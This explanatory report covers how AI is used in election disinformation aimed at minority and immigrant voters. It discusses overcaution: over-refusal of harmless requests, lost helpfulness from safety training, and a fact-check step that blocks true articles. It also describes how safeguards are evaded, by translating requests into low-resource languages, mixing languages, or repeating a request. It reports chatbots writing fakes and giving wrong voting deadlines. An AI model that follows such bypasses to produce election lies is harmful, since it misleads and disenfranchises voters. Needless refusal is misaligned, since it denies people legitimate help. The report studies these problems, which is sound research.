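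A pastor or Spanish-language radio host is less well known than a president, but their audience may trust them more. If someone faked their voice, they would also have fewer ways to tell everyone that the recording was false, whereas a president can get a denial into every national newspaper.

### The Brennan Center's tests

AI companies train their products to refuse some requests for deceptive material. For *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots between February and August 2026 to see how well this training works. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists the chatbots as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek.

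The researchers first posed as people who believed election conspiracy theories, with personas modeled on the profiles and social media feeds of real election deniers. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud, voting by noncitizens and similar claims, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, said he had feared the opposite.

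The details of the answers were less reliable. One in three responses had a factual error, and half had either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

The researchers then tried to make fakes. All the major chatbots they asked gave advice on producing convincing content. When they asked for 100 prompts for image and video tools, most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote them. Every tool they tried then produced some convincing false content. Ahmed's examples include a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo about huge numbers of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Of these, the picture of the raid is closest to the material that has frightened immigrant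 communities in the past.

Finally, they showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Since August 2026, California has required companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. Norden said Gemini had begun reading these labels, but in October *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots were not looking for them.

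Safeguards on image generation also improved little before the election. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the earlier tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT now answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons, where it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

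The tests show that mass-market tools will make election fakes, but they are less informative about fakes designed for a particular community. The claims came from conspiracy theories that circulate nationally, and immigrants feature in them mainly as supposed noncitizen voters. Norden did not describe any request for a message in a community's own voice or say which languages the researchers used, so the results may not hold for requests in Spanish or Vietnamese. He also gave no refusal rate for the image tools, saying only that each made "at least a decent number of images".

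### The 2026 midterms

By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) puts the figure for the whole 2024 cycle at $50,000. The project thought its count was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns. No federal rule governs the use of AI in such ads.

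Spending totals do not show which voters the ads were meant to reach, but the subjects of some ads are clearer. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Whatever its effect on his vote, the ad repeated an old slur about Muslims to a mostly non-Muslim audience.

For immigrants, the clearest reports concern pictures of immigration officers. The Immigrant Magazine's *Election Disinformation 2026* covers a pre-election briefing by Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship. He said researchers had documented AI-generated images of officers intimidating voters near polling places. In 2016 someone had to combine two photographs to make such a picture, and reporters could trace both originals, but an AI-generated picture may have no originals to find.

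Hickey gave no figures for how many people saw the images or stayed at home because of them. He also cautioned journalists to separate fabricated pictures from real concerns about immigration enforcement, since both can make people anxious. The harm from the fakes is hard to isolate because a naturalised citizen who avoided the polls might have been reacting to an invented image, to real arrests in her neighbourhood, or to both.

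On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was probably AI-generated and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods to users. Such repetition is a second way for AI to spread a lie, and the attacker doesn't have to pay for it. It probably had a limited audience in 2026, because only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to a survey cited by Bode and Groome.

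By early December 2026, no post-election study had surfaced showing whether AI-made messages targeted Black, Latino, Asian American or immigrant voters. A month is a short time for such research, and findings from small community organisations may not have reached a wide audience. AI-made material about Muslims and immigrants did circulate during the campaign, but it is unknown whether anyone aimed it at those communities.

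### Tailoring messages and holding conversations

Woolley's interviewees thought AI could use voter data to write a different message for each group. Experiments on personalised persuasion have given mixed results, partly because they compare different things.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's personal details with GPT-4 messages that were the same for everyone. Both kinds changed people's views, but on average the tailored messages did no better. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a different result when participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had details such as the participant's age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human opponents in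 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those details, it had no statistically significant advantage.

The first experiment is the better test of tailoring because it compares the same model's output with and without personal details, while the second mainly compares a model with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found that how developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than personalisation did. On this evidence, adjusting an argument to someone's age or party adds little to a message that is already well written.

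These experiments did not test the mimicry that Woolley's interviewees described. A message in Haitian Creole can reach someone who would never have read it in English, so the gain comes from exposure rather than a better argument. In the formula for group harm, translation raises e, while the personalisation experiments measure changes in t. Choosing which community to send a warning about immigration officers also takes very little data about individuals.

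Conversation is the newest of these tasks for campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Bayar (2026) points out in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a chatbot may, mostly by accident, give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't support.

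A covert operation could gain more from the same ability. IRA operatives had to correspond with each activist they recruited, which limited how many they could manage. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and switch languages between them. The texting that CBS News and Bayar describe is campaign outreach. It shows that the technology works at scale, but not that anyone has used it covertly against a minority community.

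### Whether the sceptics' case covers small communities

In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people greatly overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Their main reason is that changing votes is hard, whether a person or an AI writes the message. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet good studies of political advertising keep finding small effects. One analysis they cite, of 40 field experiments, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or political knowledge.

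They add that voters already have more information than they can read, so a larger supply of falsehoods may go unseen. Party loyalty, social class and personal experience shape votes more than any message does. Politicians' own lies mattered far more than AI in 2024. Woolley's article gives the example of the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, which came from the top of the Republican ticket and needed no AI to reach the whole country.

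People who monitor falsehoods in Spanish came to a similar view of that election. In *Electoral Disinformation, But No AI Revolution Ahead of the US Election — Yet* (2024), Laura Zommer, co-founder of the fact-checking organisation Factchequeado, found that AI had increased the amount of false political content but had not majorly changed how disinformers worked. The "Yet" in her title leaves open the possibility of later change. Just before the vote, The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024) described Latino voters as facing a barrage of targeted ads in Spanish, but did not describe the ads as AI-made. The sceptical case therefore had some support at community level in 2024, at least among Latinos.

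The argument about national outcomes can be entirely right even when a small community suffers serious harm. If a campaign kept 5% of a community of 60,000 from voting, the 3,000 lost votes would equal about 0.002% of the roughly 155 million cast in the 2024 presidential election. No national study could detect a loss that small, and it would almost never change who won.

Some of Simon and Altay's reasons also apply less well to suppression messages. Most of the advertising research they cite measures whether people switched candidates, but a false polling date doesn't have to change anyone's preference. They also say persuasion usually fails when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values, but an intimidating message can work on a fear the recipient already has. Gene Steinberg, who had an old conviction, already had a reason to avoid the police when the 2020 robocall told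 him voting by mail would help them find him.

Their point about an oversupply of information is also weaker for someone who reads only Vietnamese and gets most political news from two or three chat groups. But those groups may be hard for an outsider to enter, and AI does little to help with that, because a member still has to forward a stranger's message, however fluent it is.

Simon and Altay accept that AI could amplify social inequalities, and they list voter disenfranchisement among the threats that a preoccupation with AI may draw attention away from. Their paper covers broadly democratic systems, so it doesn't assess the kind of violence the Rohingya suffered.

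Neither side has much direct evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on how generative AI harms the information environment and found that only nine claimed to measure impact, all through surveys or experiments. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did not happen in 2024, but say that missing data and poor disclosure of political ads prevent firm conclusions. Those gaps are worse for a community that talks mainly in private chats. For example, it's not clear that anyone would have noticed if AI had doubled the number of false messages in a few hundred Creole-language WhatsApp groups in 2024.

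## How moderation, model refusals and fact-checking vary by language and dialect

Several defences can protect people from a false message. An AI model can refuse to write it, a separate filter can block the request, and a platform's moderators can remove the post. If the message still reaches people, a fact-checker or a chatbot can correct it. In the formula for group harm, the first three defences reduce exposure (e), while a correction reduces the effect on people already exposed (t). All four depend on a person or system that understands the language of the message.

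### Platform moderators

The best-known figures on moderation spending come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *The New York Times* reported that, according to the documents, 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. That is roughly sixty times as much per user as in the rest of the world. Facebook replied that the figures left out its partner fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

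The documents divided this budget by country, so they contain little information about languages within the United States. An hour spent reviewing American posts is counted under the United States whether the reviewer reads English or Haitian Creole. Haugen told British MPs that Ethiopia had six languages and that Facebook's safety systems covered two of them. Reuters found that in early 2015, more than two years before the army's campaign against the Rohingya, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

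Newer figures mostly cover Europe, because the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report their moderators' language skills. In its first report, in late 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one for Polish. The law requires these counts only for the EU's 24 official languages, so platforms don't have to disclose how many of their moderators read Amharic, Burmese or Haitian Creole.

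In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. It replaced them with Community Notes, which are written by users and appear only when contributors who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful. The system launched in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese, but not in Haitian Creole or Tagalog. A small language community may also have too few contributors on each side of an argument to approve a note.

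Moderation barely reaches private WhatsApp messages in any language. Meta encrypts them, so its staff can read one only if a recipient reports it.

### Which false articles a model agrees to write

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from GlobalLies, Khan and colleagues' set of 440 requests for false articles. Team members from eight regions collected false claims that local fact-checkers had debunked in 2025, 50 to 60 per region. They translated every request into Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu so they could ask for the same lie in each language.

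The researchers first tested the original claims on Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and native speakers marked the replies. Llama complied with over 97% of the Nepali requests, whichever region the claim came from. GPT-4o often complied with every request in Urdu. For claims from Cameroon, for example, it complied with 77% of requests in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

Both models were less likely to write false articles about the United States. When asked in English, Llama wrote 68% of the requested false articles about American subjects, compared with 96% to 100% for many non-Western regions. Even so, someone who asked in English for a false article about the United States would usually have got one on the first attempt.

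In the second part of the study, the researchers filled the blanks in their templates with names from 195 countries and sent the requests to Llama. This produced 669,280 replies, too many for people to read, so a second copy of Llama graded them. In English, Llama complied with 65.6% of requests using names from the United States and 65.9% for the United Kingdom, but 82.0% for Yemen and 83.3% for Eswatini.

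Countries with a lower Human Development Index (HDI), a UN measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy, tended to have higher rates. The correlation in English was −0.355, so HDI accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation between countries. The fitted line falls by 8.29 percentage points for each full point of HDI, but countries span a little under 0.6 of a point, so the trend predicts a gap of only about five percentage points between the least and most developed. The gap between Eswatini and the United States is nearly 18 percentage points, so something else must explain most of it.

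Khan and colleagues used a country's Human Development Index as a proxy for how much text about that country a model was trained on. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. The correlation was not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu. They also found no significant link between a language's share of a large multilingual text collection and its compliance rate.

The subject of the lie also affected compliance. The table shows Llama's compliance rates, averaged over all countries, for five kinds of blank and six of the eight languages.

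| The lie concerns | English | French | Urdu | Igbo | Nepali | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A religious group | 87.5% | 67.0% | 63.7% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| A nationality | 85.6% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 88.5% |
| A country | 77.4% | 70.3% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 90.1% |
| A political figure | 57.5% | 48.5% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 83.6% |
| Another public figure | 40.7% | 36.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 76.0% | 82.8% |

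In English, Llama refused to write most lies about public figures but wrote nearly nine in ten of those about religious groups, although only 19 templates had a blank for a religious group. In Turkish, it refused few lies even about public figures.

The table also casts some doubt on the claim that English is the safest language. In the first part of the study, where people marked the replies, English usually had the lowest compliance rates. In the second, which used an automated grader, Llama complied with requests about countries more often in English than in French, Urdu or Igbo. The grader may be partly responsible, since it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time overall but less often in Igbo. The data also include a Farsi compliance rate of exactly zero for one country, which looks like an error. The human-marked results are a better guide to differences between languages.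 The second, larger part is more useful for comparing countries within one language, because the grader's weaknesses in that language affect every country.

Igbo was an exception for GPT-4o, which complied less often in Igbo than in other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to refuse requests in languages it handles poorly. If so, it would probably also refuse legitimate requests in Igbo, and its compliance rate could rise as its Igbo improved.

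Weak refusals in one language can also harm people who don't speak it. If a model refuses to write a false article in English, an attacker can request the article in Nepali and translate it into English with any translation tool.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the GlobalLies test on models released in late 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a somewhat newer model, had a similar weakness on other harmful requests. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, it refused about 90% of prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. *LSR* used only 14 prompts per language, so the order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance, but the drop from English is probably real.

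### Why refusals differ between languages

Early studies suggested that language models' safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages (those with little digital text). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

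Later results are less uniform. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five companies on 315 potentially harmful requests in ten languages. They ran the models at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent each request ten times. In 22 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These included all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations, while Claude and GPT models were mostly safer in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

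The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand Bengali and found that incomprehension accounted for only about 2% of its replies. They also read 300 pairs of replies from models that did worst in English and found detailed help in English but a short refusal in the other language. A second set of prompts produced the same reversal, though partly in different models.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners need to distinguish a weak student from a hard question. They modelled the chance of a safe reply as

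P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

In the first bracket, θ is the model's general tendency to reply safely, and δ adjusts that for the language. In the second, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty this particular request has in that language. The function σ converts the difference between the brackets into a probability, and α sets how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero.

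A positive τ means that a request is harder to handle safely in a language such as Swahili than one would expect from the request's difficulty in English and the language's general effect. Zhang and colleagues found that, by this measure, 44% of the requests they compared were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. For the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%.

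Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it did account for some extreme cases. For example, one translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which a model could safely help with. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations had some cultural mismatch. Some mentioned things unfamiliar in the other culture, such as American racial slurs, and others sounded less threatening there. Thirty cases are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

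In low-resource languages, the models also more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another. An average refusal rate therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who repeats the request.

Most of these requests concerned other kinds of harm, such as theft and weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse requests for one kind of harm generally refuse others, so the results may also apply to requests for false articles. But Llama treated public figures and religious groups very differently, which suggests that refusals can vary widely even within one kind of request.

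### Filters outside the model

Many services add a safety classifier, a separate program that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Khan and colleagues ran their 669,280 requests through three generations of Meta's classifier, Llama Guard. The first two flagged at most about 10% of the requests in any language. The third, Llama Guard 3, flagged 42.6% of the English requests, 46.7% of the Arabic, 50.3% of the Urdu and 31.9% of the Farsi, but only 9.1% of the Igbo.

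Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a new category, defamation. This helps when a lie is about a person, but many lies fit no category. Their example is a request for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency. A false claim about a vaccine or a public institution can be missed for the same reason in any language. For Igbo, they think the likely cause is a lack of training data.

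Llama's own refusals don't make up for the weak filter in Igbo, because it complied with requests about countries about as often in Igbo (75.9%) as in English (77.4%). If a service used both defences, about 44% of the English requests would get through, compared with 69% of the Igbo ones and 37% of the Urdu ones. This estimate assumes that the filter catches these requests at its overall rate for each language and that the two defences fail independently. In practice they probably miss many of the same requests, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

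Every request in this test asked for false content, so the test can't measure how often the filter blocks requests for truthful content. A classifier that flagged half of everything written in Urdu would get almost the same score as Llama Guard 3.

Better filters for neglected languages are possible. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a filter trained on harmful prompts in nine languages, including some prompts collected locally in Southeast Asia. Its success rate in stopping harmful requests was 48% better than Llama Guard's. Another study they review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating a post into English before classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier. This depends on the translation preserving what made the post harmful, which is hard with slang and insults.

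Safety measures can also make a model less useful to people with harmless questions. For example, an overly cautious model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss of usefulness in six languages. They took four models, made a copy of each with the tendency to refuse removed, and gave both versions questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. A grader then chose the more helpful answer, and the loss in each language was the share of comparisons that the altered copy won.

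Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In many cases it also did less to prevent harmful answers in those languages. Refusals explained only part of the lost helpfulness, because models often answered but left out practical detail that their unrestricted copies had included. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards rarely took effect in them.

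### Dialects and mixed languages

Moderation filters can mistake harmless posts in African American English for abuse. The dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary, and words that are hostile in one setting can be friendly in another. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias started with the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

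This bias could make a manipulation campaign worse for its targets. The 2020 robocall that warned Black voters about mail ballots used polite, standard English and presented itself as civil rights advice. A biased filter might allow a transcript of the call but remove a Black voter's angry reply warning friends to ignore it. Sap's team studied classifiers, not a platform's actual removals, and companies have changed their systems since 2019, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

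Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English than to writers of standard English. The study did not test whether models are more likely to comply with a request for a suppression message in African American English than for one in standard English.

Meta hired the firm BSR to examine its moderation of posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR concluded in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts, including legitimate posts by Palestinians, more often than Hebrew ones. One possible reason was that Meta had sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Meta also had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, so harmful Hebrew posts, including abuse aimed at Palestinians, were more likely to stay up.

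Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. A moderation filter built for English will recognise most of the words in a Singlish post but may still miss an insult. Lemofouet and colleagues cite LionGuard 2, a small classifier trained on Singlish and on categories of harm specific to Singapore. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding crudely translated training data made it worse, which suggests that developers need examples from people who speak the dialect.

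Many bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, harmful requests that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Both models are now old, and researchers designed these mixtures as attacks. A family chat that moves between Spanish and English is more predictable, and models were trained on far more text like it. The results are therefore stronger evidence of what an attacker can do than of how well safeguards work for ordinary bilingual speech.

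### Checking a claim against the web

Khan and colleagues tested a simple system that looks for evidence before agreeing to write an article. Llama turned each request into a web search, the search tool returned five documents, and Llama then judged whether they supported the claim. If the documents contradicted it, the system refused to write the article. To see whether the check also blocked legitimate requests, the researchers added 400 requests based on true claims from the same fact-checking sources.

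The check reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but its benefits were uneven. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States, particularly when the request was in English, Arabic or French. Searches often worked best in the language of the place the claim was about, such as Nepali for Nepal or Farsi for Iran. In Igbo, accuracy was low no matter what the claim was about, probably because so little online news is in Igbo.

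The search also made Llama much less likely to write articles based on true claims, nearly all of which it had written without the search. When five retrieved documents neither confirmed nor contradicted a claim, the model tended to treat it as false. This is most likely to happen with true stories from places with few reporters. The tool could refuse to help a Nigerian journalist write in Igbo about a real local event because no one else had written about it yet.

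Searching more widely would not necessarily solve this, because a propagandist can fill the top search results with only a few false pages when trustworthy ones are scarce.

### Wrong answers to voters' questions

Some voters now check rumours by asking a chatbot. If someone hears a false rumour that the deadline for mail ballots has changed, a good answer can correct it, but a bad one may unintentionally have the same effect as a voter suppression message.

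Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. In the survey that Bode and Groome cited, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 election. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The second survey's question may have covered past elections and AI summaries in search results, which many people read without seeking them out.

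The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots just before the midterms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

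Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have registered too late. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

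Other tests produced very different error rates, largely because they used different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county, and 48% of the time the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, testers rated about half of all answers inaccurate, including a claim by Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but these figures can't show by how much.

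Chatbots may be especially prone to errors about places with their own election rules. Local Government Lawyer describes a test by the British think tank Demos, which questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on one day before the 2026 Scottish election. Some answers gave the wrong election date or the wrong voter ID rules. One invented a candidate, and others made up scandals about expenses and nepotism. Voters need photo ID for UK Parliament elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections, so a chatbot that relied on the more widely published British rule would mislead Scottish voters. A single day's test can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that sharing a language with a larger neighbour can itself lead to errors.

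The best comparison between languages is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models the same questions in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five that assumed a false or misleading claim. They compiled correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources, and seven analysts scored the replies with some help from a language model.

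Across all six models, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the English score and the reported drop.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
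| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Most of the gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers often had the main fact right but left out a deadline, an accepted form of ID or the option of casting a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the voter is eligible. On the basic question of whether a person could vote by mail in their state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, compared with 77% of the English ones. Outright errors and outdated information were also more common in Spanish, affecting 18% of answers compared with 12% in English. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so a reader would have had no obvious sign that anything was missing.

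Some of the mistakes could have had serious consequences in either language. Several models implied that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states. In two answers, Muse Spark gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The Texas robocall spread the same falsehood in 2020, but in this case no one was spreading it deliberately.

The models did much better when a question contained a false claim, refuting it in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) likewise found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, argued there that chatbots can be fairly compared only with ordinary search engines, which have never been neutral or fully reliable either.

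False claims about fraud are easier for models than questions about mail ballots, probably because journalists have debunked the famous claims many times and models can draw on that work in any language. A change to Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature gets much less coverage. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to new or very local falsehoods, and a rumour circulating among a few thousand immigrants in one city would usually be both.

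Even a correct refutation was less useful in Spanish. Voters who have heard two contradictory claims about a deadline need some way to decide between them. The models pointed users to official sources in 81% of their English answers to loaded questions, but in 69% of their Spanish ones. One in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% in English. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works with state officials on elections, has also criticised AI platforms for failing to direct voters to official sites, though it credited them with better factual accuracy.

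The 16-point gap is an estimate, because the researchers asked each question once and a model can give a different answer the next time. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely, and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces. Those choices should affect English and Spanish results about equally, though, and every model did worse in Spanish.

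Spanish is also an easy case, because it has hundreds of millions of speakers, an enormous amount of text online, and material published by many US election offices. De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages but did not test any. The gap could well be larger for Haitian Creole or Hmong, where a model has far less text to learn from and fewer official pages to search.

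## Whether suppression messages keep targeted people from voting

When refusals, filters and moderators all fail, a suppression message reaches its intended audience. The share who then do not vote is the factor t in the formula for group harm. It is hard to measure because deliberately misleading real voters raises legal and ethical problems. Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, knew of no field experiment that had done so. The evidence instead comes from people who happened to receive such messages, from experiments with lawful advertising and from one mock election.

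### Recording the ads on people's screens

During the 2016 US campaign, Young Mie Kim's team collected Facebook ads without Facebook's help. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) compares the ads people saw with whether they voted.

About 13,500 people agreed to use EScope, a browser tool that worked like an ad blocker but recorded ads instead of hiding them. They used it from 28 September until election day, 8 November, and 10,441 also completed a survey about their background and politics. The sample closely resembled the voting-age population in race, education, income, age and region. After the election, the polling firm that had recruited the participants worked with a data company to look them up in state voting records, then gave the researchers the results without names.

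The researchers searched for suppression ads using phrases typical of known Russian ads, and human coders checked the results. They counted 59,771 ads of four types: calls to boycott the election, deception about how to vote, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate of the viewer's own side. None of the sponsors had filed reports with federal authorities. Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that 17% of the campaigns had links to Russian operations.

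This definition of suppression is broad. It includes ads for Jill Stein, which encourage people to vote, and can include attacks on Hillary Clinton, which could be ordinary campaigning. Kim and colleagues took the viewer's party into account because they reasoned that criticism of a party's candidate can discourage that party's supporters from voting. An attack on Clinton could therefore count as suppression when a Democrat saw it but not when a Republican did. Barncard's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* reports that boycott calls were the most common type, but the main results combine all four types.

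Nonwhite people in the minority-majority counties of battleground states, where more than half of the voting-age population is nonwhite, received the most suppression ads. They received four times as many as their white neighbours, according to Barncard, and nearly ten times as many as white people in white-majority counties of non-battleground states, according to Kim. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and party, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). According to *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary for journalists, neither education nor income was associated with exposure.

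Earlier studies of how the Internet Research Agency (IRA) chose its targets relied on data that the platforms had selected, so a separate source is valuable. But because many of the known Russian ads addressed Black audiences, a search based on the ads' wording could miss suppression ads that used different language for other groups.

### The 1.86-point gap in turnout

People who saw suppression ads differed from those who did not, so a simple comparison of their turnout would be misleading. Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing, which gives some unexposed people more weight and others less until the two groups match, in this case on 35 characteristics including race, party, candidate preference and past voting. For example, if 30% of the exposed group but only 15% of the unexposed group were Black, each Black person in the unexposed group would count roughly double.

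After balancing, turnout was 65.89% among exposed people and 67.75% among unexposed people, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points. Among people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was 5.7 points, but such exact matches are rare, so this estimate is less reliable.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether exposure in 2016 was associated with turnout in 2012, which the ads could not have affected. They found no association, so the exposed group was probably not just people who had always voted less.

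Other comparisons gave weaker results. Turnout was lower among people who saw suppression ads than among those who saw only other political ads, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor did their turnout differ significantly from that of people who saw no political ads. These comparisons use fewer people, so they could have missed a real effect. But if the ads discouraged voting, their viewers should have voted less than similar people who saw no political ads, and the study did not establish that they did.

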